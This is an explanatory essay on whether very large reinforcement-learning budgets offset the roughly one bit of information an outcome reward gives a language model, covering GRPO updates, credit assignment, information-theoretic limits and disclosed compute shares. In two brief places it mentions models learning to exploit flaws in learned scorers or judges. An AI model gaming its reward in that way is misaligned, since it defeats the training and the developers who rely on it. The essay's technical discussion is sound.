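# Whether very large reinforcement-learning budgets make up for how little an outcome reward tells a language model

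## How outcome rewards train a language model

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a score, and an optimiser makes the actions that led to good scores more frequent. Developers of large language models use it on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code with a set of tests. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) describes it as a standard way to train reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The score often depends only on the end result, so a model can write thirty thousand tokens of working and receive a single right-or-wrong score, which carries at most about one bit of information. Developers still give this training a large share of their computing power, and researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from so little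 information per attempt, even over an enormous number of attempts.

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position it computes a probability for every token that might come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a developer runs trillions of tokens of existing text through the model. At each position, the optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually follows slightly more likely, so every token supplies a correction. The result is a base model, which continues text. It can already solve some problems some of the time, because its training text includes a lot of worked mathematics and code. The probability that a single attempt at a problem succeeds is the model's pass rate on that problem.

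In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task instead of imitating existing text. Each complete attempt, called an episode, must be scored. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, distinguishes the learned scoring model that developers use to tune a model to human preferences from the ordinary program used in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), such as a unit test or an exact-match check. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used such programs to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model, without first training it on human-written solutions. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a specified format, such as inside a box, so that a rule could compare it with the correct answer. For competition programming, a compiler ran the code against prepared test cases. Attempts that enclosed their reasoning in the required tags received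 a second reward of equal weight. The developers avoided using neural networks to score reasoning because they had observed that models in large training runs learn to exploit the flaws of such scorers.

### One update, step by step

Suppose the model gets one question and writes eight answers. The answers differ because the model draws each token at random according to the probabilities it computes. A checker gives 1 to each right answer and 0 to each wrong one, and two of the eight are right, so the average reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Subtracting this average from an answer's reward gives that answer's advantage, which is 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 for each of the two right answers and 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 for each of the six wrong ones.

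The optimiser now treats the eight answers much as it treated text in pretraining, except that it multiplies each correction by the advantage of the answer. In symbols, with A for the advantage of an answer, the parameters move in the direction of

A × (gradient of log p(token 1) + gradient of log p(token 2) + … + gradient of log p(last token)),

added up over the eight answers, where p is the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. Tokens in the right answers become likelier with weight 0.75, and tokens in the wrong answers become less likely with weight 0.25. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) puts ordinary fine-tuning on human-selected examples into the same formula, with a fixed weight of 1. Methods of this family go by the name of policy gradients.

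*DeepSeekMath* also introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that subtracts the group's average reward from the reward for each attempt. The older standard method, PPO, trained a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO replaces that network with a handful of extra attempts at the same question. Rewards have to be compared within one question because questions vary so much in difficulty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a reward of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard theorem and poor on easy arithmetic.

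The original algorithm also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The values for groups of eight are as follows.

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage, right / wrong | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none / 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.875 / −0.125 | +2.65 / −0.38 |
| 2 | +0.75 / −0.25 | +1.73 / −0.58 |
| 4 | +0.5 / −0.5 | +1 / −1 |
| 7 | +0.125 / −0.875 | +0.38 / −2.65 |
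| 8 | 0 / none | 0 |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives groups with mostly right or mostly wrong answers more weight relative to evenly split ones. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as a difficulty bias, since very easy and very hard questions have small standard deviations, and dividing by a small number can make the updates unstable. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out. For large groups, the difference can be stated exactly. The update follows the gradient of the pass rate p if the division is left out, but *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) recounts a result that the division makes it follow the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p) instead. The slope of that function with respect to p, 1/√(p(1 − p)), is largest where the model almost always fails or almost always succeeds.

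Rescaling does not help in the top and bottom rows of the table, where all eight answers get the same reward and every advantage is therefore zero. The model learns nothing from the compute used on those attempts. *RePO* (2025) notes that this happens most on tasks that are far too easy or far too hard for the model. DAPO, another variant, filters such groups out of the update.

A training run repeats this loop many times. For R1-Zero, *DeepSeek-R1* reports 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per update and 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million attempts. Training penalized the model for drifting too far from a reference copy, which the developers refreshed every 400 updates, and a clipping rule limited how far any one batch could move the probabilities. Over the run, the model's average pass rate on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to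 77.9%.

### Credit for the whole attempt

One of the two right answers in the example may well spend a paragraph on a useless substitution before starting again. The optimiser reinforces that substitution with the same weight, +0.75, as the step that solved the problem. If a wrong answer has nine sound steps and an error in the last, all ten get a weight of −0.25. The final reward applies to every step and does not identify the one that decided the outcome. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this the credit-assignment problem.

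Training works despite this because misplaced credit partly cancels. If all eight answers open with the same sentence, the pushes on that sentence add up to 2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 0. If the useless substitution occurs in one right answer and three wrong ones, its pushes also add up to zero, and a fourth wrong answer containing it would make the sum negative. Over enough groups, the average push on a step approaches the difference the step makes to the chance of success. This may take a great many groups. Two long attempts rarely share the same wording beyond the first few lines, so most of the cancelling has to happen through parameters that similar passages share. A detour from which the model always recovers doesn't change the chance of success, so the reward doesn't discourage it.

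Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, looked for such errors in a small but real training run, using GRPO on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, marked the local mistakes inside answers that had earned a positive advantage. At the checkpoints they examined over the first 50 updates, between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens lay inside marked errors, and all of them received positive credit. These are raw counts based on another model's judgement, so they show that the errors persist but not how much harm they do. When the researchers reduced the positive credit given to tokens that were surprisingly improbable in their context, average accuracy over eight benchmarks rose from 28.6% to 31.8%. Misplaced credit therefore appears to lower accuracy, but a difference of about three points suggests that it does not severely impair training.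 In a separate artificial task, where the researchers knew the value of every step, the harm grew as attempts got longer and as groups got smaller, so it may be greater on tasks that take a model hours.

The best-known complaint about outcome rewards comes from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that reinforcement learning is terrible, stupid and crazy, and that it amounts to "sucking supervision through a straw". In his example, a model makes a hundred attempts at a problem and three reach the correct answer. Training then makes every token in those three attempts more likely, including the steps that went wrong. He said a person would never learn this way, but would go back over the solution and sort the good parts from the bad.

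Karpathy also said that everything before reinforcement learning was "much worse", which people who repeat his straw remark tend to leave out. Earlier training imitated people, so it needed an expert's solution for every kind of problem. Developers don't need the expert when the answer can be checked, and Karpathy granted that the model may then find solutions no human would have come up with. His complaint is about the efficiency of a single attempt. He did not claim that a few million attempts deliver too little, and his complaint does not imply it. He expected better algorithms to come from some form of review of the model's own work. He doubted that scoring each step separately would be an easy fix, because a model that serves as judge can itself be cheated.

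### What "overcoming the limit" could mean

The question of whether scale overcomes the limit of outcome rewards can mean any of three things, and people often use evidence about one to answer another.

People who ask whether a large budget makes up for sparse rewards may want to know whether a whole run collects enough signal to change the model in the way its developers want. Each reward carries little information, but R1-Zero received 5.3 million of them, and the answer depends on how the total information compares with how much the model has to change. They may instead be asking whether the training is worth the money. Later in that run, a single attempt could reach 65,536 tokens. The developer pays for all of them, but they don't make the reward more informative, so the same compute might have achieved more in pretraining or with richer feedback. Or they may want to know whether the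 trained model can reason in ways the base model could not, or only does reliably what the base model did occasionally.

R1-Zero's AIME score rose by 62 percentage points, which is strong evidence that the outcome signal was sufficient for competition mathematics. The rise does not show whether the training was worth its cost, since it includes no comparison with another use of the money. It also does not show whether the model gained new abilities, because a model that solves 15.6% of problems at the first attempt might already solve most of them within a thousand. A year earlier, *DeepSeekMath* had found that reinforcement learning improved the answer that a majority of the model's attempts agreed on, but not pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. The developers concluded that training had apparently made correct answers more prominent without adding to the model's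 fundamental capabilities. They suspected that their narrow choice of training questions was part of the reason.

New reasoning is a solution method that the trained model produces and that the base model does not produce within a stated, large sampling budget. The definition needs a budget because a language model gives every token a probability above zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that the model therefore gives some probability to every finite text that the rules of generation allow, so no solution would be new if "new" meant that the base model could never produce it. Elicitation, by contrast, is training that makes a behaviour more likely when the base model could already produce it at a practical rate.

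Reinforcement learning can appear to give a model a new ability when the model is tested with too few attempts per problem. One of Wu and colleagues' own tasks is to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points match. On a version with 20 points, the model solved 0% of the puzzles in one attempt before reinforcement learning and 88% after it. With 256 attempts per puzzle, the untrained model solved 29%, and with 4,096 it solved 90%.

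Failure to find a solution also doesn't prove that a model can't produce one. If a model's pass rate on a question is s, it succeeds at least once in n independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 attempts without a success, the pass rate is below about 0.037%, or one in 2,700, with 95% confidence. By the same formula, 256 failures show only that it is below 1.2%. Their comparisons used budgets from 256 to 16,384 attempts, so even within one paper, the highest pass rate an "unsolved" question could plausibly have varies by a factor of more than sixty.

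The definition refers to a method, not just a right answer, because a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by guessing. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) raises this objection for tasks with numeric answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a program that picked one at random would be right at least once in 4,096 tries about 98% of the time. Counting methods is harder than checking answers, but *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) attempts it by sorting verified answers into distinct kinds of solution and reporting how many kinds appear in samples of up to 512 responses per question. Sampling settings also matter. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026) examines whether a different sampling policy would let the base model match the trained one, so a claim of novelty should state the sampling settings as well as the number of attempts.

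The size of the budget also affects what training can reach. A group in which every attempt fails doesn't change the model, so a method must appear at least once before the optimiser can strengthen it. At a pass rate of 0.037%, a group of 16 attempts contains a success about once in 170 groups, and R1-Zero went through its questions only 1.6 times. Direct practice on a question that hard would almost never produce a success to reinforce. The method could still emerge if training on easier questions first made its parts more common.

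## How much information one episode can carry

John Schulman worked out an upper limit on how much a policy gradient can learn from one episode. He published it in September 2025 in *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines. LoRA trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the model's own weights fixed. In the company's reinforcement-learning experiments, it matched full training even at its smallest setting. Schulman argued that this was because each episode gives the parameters very little to store.

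An event of probability p carries −log₂(p) bits of information when it happens, so a fair coin toss carries one bit and an event with a one-in-eight chance carries three. The entropy of an uncertain quantity, written H, is the average number of bits gained by learning its value. The mutual information of two quantities, written I, is the average number of bits by which learning one reduces the uncertainty about the other.

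### Where the limit comes from

For a single episode, the update from the previous section has the form

G = S × Adv.

S is the gradient of the log-probability of the whole episode. It contains one number for each parameter and gives the direction to move the parameters to make this text more likely. Adv, the advantage, is a single number. The unknown is the reward function R, which is the rule the checker uses to turn attempts into rewards. For a mathematics question with one correct answer, R amounts to that answer, which the checker has but the model doesn't. Schulman asks how much G can reveal about R to someone who already knows the current model and its training history.

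The model draws its text from its own probabilities without access to the checker, so S by itself carries no information about R. Anyone with the model and the text of an attempt could compute S to the last decimal before the checker ran. They would have to wait only for the number that multiplies it. In symbols, the argument is

I(G; R | history) ≤ I((S, Adv); R | history) = I(Adv; R | S, history) ≤ H(Adv).

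The first step uses the data processing inequality, under which no calculation on a message can add information about its source. The optimiser computes G from S and Adv, so G cannot carry more information about R than that pair does. The equality removes S, which is independent of R, and leaves the information in the advantage. The last step holds because a quantity cannot carry more information than its entropy. With a right-or-wrong reward and a fixed baseline, the advantage has two possible values, so its entropy is at most one bit.

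Multiplying G by one of two numbers adds at most one bit about what the checker rewards, even though G contains billions of numbers and a long attempt affects nearly all of them. Those numbers carry a lot of information, but it is about which text the model happened to write. GRPO's refinements, such as clipping an update or dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, cannot raise this limit because they are further calculations on the same rewards.

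A finer reward can raise the limit on how much information one episode carries. Thinking Machines put that limit at about log₂(B) bits when the advantage has B distinct levels, which gives 4 bits for sixteen levels. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rewards for correctness and format were equal, so their total had three possible values and could carry up to log₂(3) ≈ 1.6 bits. Once the model followed the format every time, the format reward was predictable and added no information.

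The derivation assumes that S is independent of R. That assumption is safe when a model writes a proof and then submits it, but less safe for a coding agent that runs tests during an episode. The test results reflect part of what the checker rewards, and the agent's later text depends on them, so S may carry some information about R. One bit per episode is then no longer a strict limit, although the update is still zero whenever the advantage is zero. Schulman also warned that the claim may apply only to policy gradients. An algorithm that trained the model to predict what it observes could extract more information from the same episode.

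### A right-or-wrong reward compared with a label

Dwarkesh Patel has put numbers on the contrast with pretraining. He takes an answer one token long, to which the model gives probability p, so p is also its pass rate. In pretraining, the optimiser receives the correct token (the label) whatever the model would have guessed. Seeing it yields −log₂(p) bits, which is more the less likely the model thought it. In reinforcement learning, the model commits to a guess and receives only a right or a wrong. The average information in that reward is the binary entropy

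H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

| Pass rate | Bits from a label | Average bits from a reward | Label ÷ reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.47 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.08 | 82 |
| 0.0001 | 13.3 | 0.0015 | about 9,000 |

The reward column falls because a model that nearly always fails learns almost nothing from failing again. At a pass rate of 0.01, a failure carries 0.0145 bits. A success carries 6.6 bits, exactly as many as the label, because it identifies the correct answer. The average is 0.01 × 6.6 + 0.99 × 0.0145 ≈ 0.08 bits per episode. So "one bit per episode" is a limit on the average, and a rare success can carry much more. A developer therefore gains little by collecting successes and using them as labels if the only way to find them is to sample until the checker accepts one, because at pass rate p the successes contribute p × (−log₂ p) bits per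 attempt, which never exceeds about 0.53.

A label carries at least as much information on average as a reward, because anyone who has the correct answer can work out whether the guess was correct. The two formulas seem to show the opposite above a pass rate of 0.5. At 0.9 they give 0.15 bits for the label and 0.47 for the reward, but these figures aren't comparable, because −log₂(p) is the surprise in one particular outcome, while H(p) is an average over two. A fair comparison averages both over every answer that might turn out to be correct. If the model gives three possible answers accurate probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the label carries 1.16 bits on average and the reward 0.81. With only two possible answers the two are equal, because learning that one is wrong identifies the other. The gap is still small when the model has narrowed the question down to a few candidates.

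Real answers are much longer than one token, which changes what the comparison means. Thinking Machines note that the text used to train language models usually has a loss of around one bit per token, so a worked solution of several thousand tokens supplies several thousand bits, while a reward supplies one. They put the difference at roughly a factor of a thousand per token. In Patel's one-token case, the text is the correct answer, so both columns of the table measure information about the same thing. In a long solution, the thousands of bits also describe wording and layout, while the single bit describes only what the checker rewards, so the factor of a thousand compares information about different things. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, accepts the count and uses this difference in what the bits describe to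 explain why training works.

### Whether the pass rate belongs on a log scale

The entropy curve looks fairly favorable to reinforcement learning on a linear axis, because the reward carries at least half a bit at every pass rate between about 0.11 and 0.89, which is 78% of the axis. Patel calls that picture misleading and redraws it with pass rate on a logarithmic scale, so that the step from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes up as much room as the step from 1 in 10 to 1. If the axis starts at 1 in 100,000, roughly the chance that an untrained model picks the right token from its vocabulary, the same half-bit region covers only 18% of it.

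He makes the change so that equal distances on the axis stand for equal amounts of compute. He argues that because the scaling laws of pretraining are power laws, each tenfold improvement in pass rate should take the same number of FLOPs (arithmetic operations). This doesn't follow. If the pass rate grew as a power of compute, each tenfold improvement would multiply the compute by the same factor, so later improvements would take far more FLOPs than early ones. The published laws also describe the loss, not the pass rate. For a one-token answer, the loss is −log₂(p), where p is the pass rate. Raising the pass rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 cuts the loss by a fifth, from 16.6 bits to 13.3, while raising it from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 halves the loss, from 6.6 bits to 3.3. If the loss falls as a power of compute, halving it takes a much larger multiple of the compute already used than cutting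 it by a fifth.

On either reading, most of the compute goes to high pass rates, where rewards compare best with labels, and Patel's axis makes that region too small. Even this correction isn't very reliable, because the laws describe an average over all tokens in a large body of text. They don't describe how fast a model improves on one kind of question, let alone how fast it improves through reinforcement learning.

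The number of attempts a model needs is a better justification for the log scale. A model with pass rate p needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed once, and about 3/p for a 95% chance of at least one success. Each step to the left on Patel's axis therefore means ten times as many attempts to get the first success. An untrained model guessing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 would need around 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance. Hard tasks span many powers of ten in pass rate, and a linear axis would squeeze them all into its left edge.

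The table alone supports Patel's practical conclusion, without the compute argument. Outcome rewards are a very poor way to teach a model something it almost never gets right, but a reasonable one once pretraining has raised the pass rate to a few per cent or more. Developers do start with pass rates in that range. R1-Zero, for example, solved 15.6% of AIME problems at the first attempt before reinforcement learning. An average of 15.6% gives at most H(0.156) = 0.62 bits per attempt, and only if the model has the same pass rate on every problem. A model that always solved 15.6% of the problems and never solved the others would have the same average but get no information from any of them, so the average alone doesn't show how many problems are informative.

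### Groups of attempts

Two calculations give different upper limits on the information in a group of K attempts at the same question. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) puts the relevant information at K × H(p) bits per question, where H(p) is the entropy of one reward at pass rate p. For right-or-wrong rewards, that is at most K bits. The other calculation gives log₂(K + 1) bits. For eight attempts at a pass rate of 0.5, the first gives 8 bits and the second 3.2.

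The smaller number is correct if we record only how many attempts succeeded, because that count can take K + 1 values, from 0 to K. But GRPO also uses which attempts succeeded, because it gives each attempt its own advantage, so successes on attempts 1 and 5 produce a different update from successes on attempts 3 and 8. Two successes among eight attempts can fall in 28 ways, so knowing which two succeeded adds log₂(28) ≈ 4.8 bits to knowing the count. With eight independent attempts at a pass rate of 0.5, the count holds about 2.5 of the 8 bits, and knowing which attempts succeeded adds the other 5.5.

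The smaller ceiling also has a sounder derivation, which applies to questions with a single correct answer. If eight attempts at an AIME problem end in five different numbers, at most one of those numbers is correct. Attempts that end in the same number get the same reward, so repeated answers add no information about the correct answer. Only six patterns of reward are possible, one for each number being correct and one in which all eight attempts fail, so the group carries at most log₂(6) ≈ 2.6 bits about the correct answer. If all eight answers differ, there are nine patterns and the ceiling is log₂(9) ≈ 3.2 bits.

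The two ceilings are compatible because K × H(p) treats the rewards as independent coin tosses, while repeated or mutually exclusive answers make the rewards depend on one another. For short-answer mathematics, the logarithmic ceiling is tighter when the group is large and the pass rate is moderate. When the task is to write a program, one success doesn't rule out another, so any combination of the eight programs may pass. That gives 256 possible patterns, and K × H(p) is the appropriate limit.

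Subtracting the group's average reward makes it easy to overcount the information in the rewards. In a group of eight attempts, each attempt's advantage depends on all eight rewards and can take fifteen different values. At a pass rate of 0.5, its entropy is about 3.4 bits. The eight advantages together hold at most 8 bits, because the optimiser computes them all from eight right-or-wrong rewards. Adding their entropies gives about 27 bits because it counts the same rewards repeatedly. Schulman's formula correctly bounds a single episode, but for a group it has to be applied to all the rewards together.

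A low pass rate reduces the information in a group of attempts, as it does for a single attempt. The values below are for groups of eight independent attempts. The last column gives the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure, 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸, where p is the pass rate. The formula is from *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero.

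| Pass rate | Ceiling for the group, 8 × H(p) | Chance that the group changes the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 bits | 99% |
| 0.1 | 3.8 bits | 57% |
| 0.01 | 0.65 bits | 8% |
| 0.0001 | 0.012 bits | 0.08% |

Zhu and colleagues tried to keep each group of eight attempts close to half successes and half failures. When only one or two attempts succeeded, they restarted the model partway through a successful attempt to make success more likely. They restarted it partway through a failed attempt when six or seven succeeded, which made success less likely. They trained the model only on the text it wrote after the restart. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, a 14-billion-parameter model matched ordinary training's best score of 27.4% after 66 hours instead of 133, and later reached 29.5%. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics matched ordinary training's best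 score on AIME 2025, within the variation between evaluations, after 140 steps instead of 230.

The speedups suggest that a pass rate near 50% helps in practice, but entropy may not be the reason, because the number of right-wrong pairs in a group, the size of the advantages and the chance of a usable group also peak at 50%. In the coding runs, some of the time saved also came from replaying old text instead of generating new text. Each score is an average over repeated evaluations of the same trained model, not over separate training runs, so it is unclear how much the gain would vary between runs.

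### What the limit leaves open

The derivation gives an upper limit, and a model can learn much less than that. Thinking Machines give the example of a model that never earns any reward, so its advantage has zero entropy. In less extreme cases, the reward for a single attempt carries no information because the text already shows whether it succeeded. For instance, if a model runs out of space before writing a final answer, it has certainly failed, and the reward adds nothing even if the pass rate on the question is exactly 0.5. The optimiser may also waste most of the information it does receive if it takes a small step, or if the credit for a useful move is spread across thousands of other tokens.

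How far these bits go also depends on how many reward functions were plausible beforehand, since the bits are information about the reward function. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), which covers learning agents in general, compares two cases. If a designer knows that an agent will face one of K arcade games, at most log K bits identify which one, so 5 bits are enough for 32 games. If the agent might instead control a robot in any physical setting, the number of bits required is typically infinite or extremely large, and a hundred bits would barely be a start. Predicting whether training will succeed therefore requires an estimate of how much the model still has to learn, as well as a count of bits per episode.

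The number of bits also does not measure how far the model's behaviour changes. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves a similar limit for a simpler procedure, in which a developer trains several models and uses correctness feedback to pick one. Choosing among eight finished models introduces at most three bits, but the proof does not limit the improvement, because one bit is enough to choose between a perfect model and a poor one. A policy gradient builds up its result over many updates instead of picking from a finished set, but there too the number of bits in the feedback does not measure the size of its effect.

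The strength of an update follows yet another formula. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) shows that, for recent variants of GRPO without the penalty for drifting from a reference model, the length of the gradient for one question is at most M × σ. Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and M limits how sharply the probability of any one attempt responds to the parameters. With rewards of +1 and −1, σ falls from 1 when half the attempts succeed to about 0.2 when 1% do, while the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.08. The maximum gradient length thus shrinks to a fifth and the information to a twelfth, so gradient length is not a good measure of information. How much a gradient of a given length changes behaviour depends on the model. Morris and colleagues obtained a large gain on school mathematics by training only 13 parameters.

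## How much compute reinforcement learning gets, and how many bits it buys

If an episode carries at most about one bit, the total signal depends on how many episodes the developer runs. DeepSeek ran few for V3 in late 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor) for pretraining and 5,000 for post-training, or 0.2% as much. Post-training included fine-tuning on examples as well as reinforcement learning. V3 also learned from the outputs of R1 models, whose own training isn't included in the post-training figure. For R1, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts reinforcement learning at 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of what the underlying model's pretraining took.

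### What developers have disclosed

When OpenAI presented o3, a reasoning model, it said that training had used ten times as much compute as for o1, which it had released four months earlier. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that this ratio almost certainly refers to reinforcement learning alone. OpenAI's chart starts with a version of o1 that was trained with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25% on AIME, which would be implausible if the chart's compute figures included pretraining. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much compute o1 took, so the size of either budget can't be worked out from the ratio.

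In June 2025, the industry analysts Dylan Patel and AJ wrote in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that spending on reinforcement learning was still generally small compared with spending on pretraining. A month later, Elon Musk's company xAI said in *Grok 4* (2025) that it had run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. A chart at the launch showed equal compute for the two stages, which TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025) called an industry first. According to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, xAI said Grok 4 used ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute as Grok 3. If both models used the same amount of pretraining compute, Grok 3's reinforcement learning used about a tenth as much compute as its pretraining.

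R&D World also reported xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba's claim that Grok 4 had ten times more reinforcement-learning compute than any rival model. xAI had no obvious way to know what its rivals had spent, and the announcement has no figure in FLOP or GPU-hours. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* noted after the launch that xAI had published no model card and no description of how it built the model.

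*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget above 10% of the cost of pretraining, at least fifty times V3's share a year before. DeepSeek argued that open models were falling behind closed ones partly because developers of open models invested too little in post-training. The budget covers reinforcement learning on separate specialist models, in fields such as mathematics and agentic coding, as well as on the final model. DeepSeek used the specialist models to generate training data for the final model, which it then trained with thousands of steps of reinforcement learning.

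DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) again describes specialist models, but the final model learns by matching their token probabilities rather than from rewards. The post-training share of V4's compute would therefore overstate the share spent on reinforcement learning. The model card from DeepSeek (2026) lists 49 billion active parameters (those used for each token) for the larger version but doesn't give the training compute.

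Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers, has gone furthest in shifting compute to reinforcement learning. It wrote in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026) that it had scaled reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained model as the previous version, and that post-training had used more compute than pretraining the base model. If nearly all of that post-training compute went to reinforcement learning, the previous version had already received at least a twentieth of the pretraining budget. The post doesn't give the size of the base model, which matters because a small model's pretraining takes less compute to match.

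In *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026), Cursor stated that 85% of the model's compute went into "additional training and RL" on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot. That is 5.7 times the compute of the base model, but the additional training probably includes a lot of next-token prediction. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that Cursor continued pretraining the previous version, built on the same base, on a large, mostly code dataset before any reinforcement learning. Without a breakdown, the 85% is only an upper limit on reinforcement learning's share.

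Other large developers have published less. Epoch AI's 2025 survey of the public evidence had no figure for Google and, for Anthropic, only a January 2025 remark by chief executive Dario Amodei that every company's spending on reinforcement learning was still small. In the survey's figures, reinforcement learning took under 1% of pretraining compute for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and under 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, although both models had first learned from text written by other companies' reasoning models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, March 2026) found that companies still rarely disclose how they divide their compute. So the evidence that reinforcement learning can take as much compute as pretraining comes mainly from xAI and Cursor, each of which was promoting a new product.

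### Why FLOP, GPU-hours and money give different shares

Reinforcement learning's share of compute depends on the unit of measurement, because it uses hardware differently from pretraining. In pretraining, a GPU processes thousands of known tokens at once. In reinforcement learning, the model must first write its attempts one token at a time, and the GPU spends much of that time moving parameters out of memory instead of calculating. Denain and Wu assume that pretraining reaches 15% to 35% of a GPU's peak speed and reinforcement learning 5% to 20%. Their appendix gives 1% to 10% for reinforcement learning, so their estimate of that figure is rough.

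Suppose a company splits its GPU time equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and its GPUs reach 25% of peak speed in pretraining and 10% in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then accounts for half of the GPU-hours but only 29% of the FLOP. If its GPUs reach only 3% of peak speed in reinforcement learning, that share falls to 11%. xAI didn't specify the unit in which Grok 4's pretraining and reinforcement learning compute were equal. If it was GPU time, reinforcement learning accounted for well under half of the FLOP.

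Estimates of the compute used for DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning vary widely. Epoch AI reported an estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20% of pretraining. But the reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU-hours on H800s, which could deliver only 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP at their peak 16-bit speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Faster 8-bit arithmetic raises the maximum to about 8 × 10²³, but reinforcement learning runs far below peak speed, so the estimate was almost certainly too high. At 5% to 20% of the 16-bit peak, those hours amount to between 2.6 × 10²² and 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about 1% to 3.5% of the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for pretraining, although the reinforcement learning took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining.

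A budget measured in money includes costs that neither unit counts. A coding agent needs a computer to work on, and Dylan Patel and AJ say that most such environments run on servers without GPUs. For Composer 2, Cursor ran virtual machines with complete development environments, on a platform that manages hundreds of thousands of them in each cluster. Developers also pay people with doctorates to write questions and grading rubrics. But some of the computing may add almost no cost, since Patel and AJ knew of at least one laboratory that generated training data on machines that customers weren't using at the time.

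These shares also refer only to the final training run, which is a minor part of what a company spends on compute for research and development. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai over roughly the following year. Experiments make up part of the rest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts a single experiment on how reinforcement learning scales at 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. The upper figure is two thirds of what R1's entire reinforcement learning used.

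### Ord's estimate

In an October 2025 essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that reinforcement learning offers a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining does.

For pretraining, Ord starts with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. Identifying one of them takes about 16 bits if all are treated as equally likely, and about 11 bits if their frequencies are taken into account. As the model learns to use context, the next token becomes more predictable, and Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of the training. He checks this against GPT-4, which he takes to have 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ tokens of training text. The parameters occupy about 3 × 10¹³ bits of storage, which again gives 3 bits per token. This agreement only weakly supports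 his estimate, because a parameter's storage size depends on the number format the developer chose, and what the model has learned need not fill that space.

The estimate for reinforcement learning depends mainly on the assumed length of an episode. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem and the May 2025 version used 23,000, so Ord takes more than 10,000 tokens as typical. At one bit per episode, each token the model writes yields less than 0.0001 bits. For agents, he uses tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. METR allowed o3 about 16 million tokens per task, including the text it read, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that such a task requires about a million tokens of output, which brings the yield below a millionth of a bit per token.

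Dividing 3 bits by these two figures gives ratios of 30,000 and 3 million, both above the corresponding end of his published range. For the ratio to be 1,000, episodes would have to be only about 330 tokens long at 3 bits per token of text, or 1,000 tokens long at 1 bit per token. Those lengths are short for a reasoning model, so the upper part of the range is more relevant to current training than the lower part.

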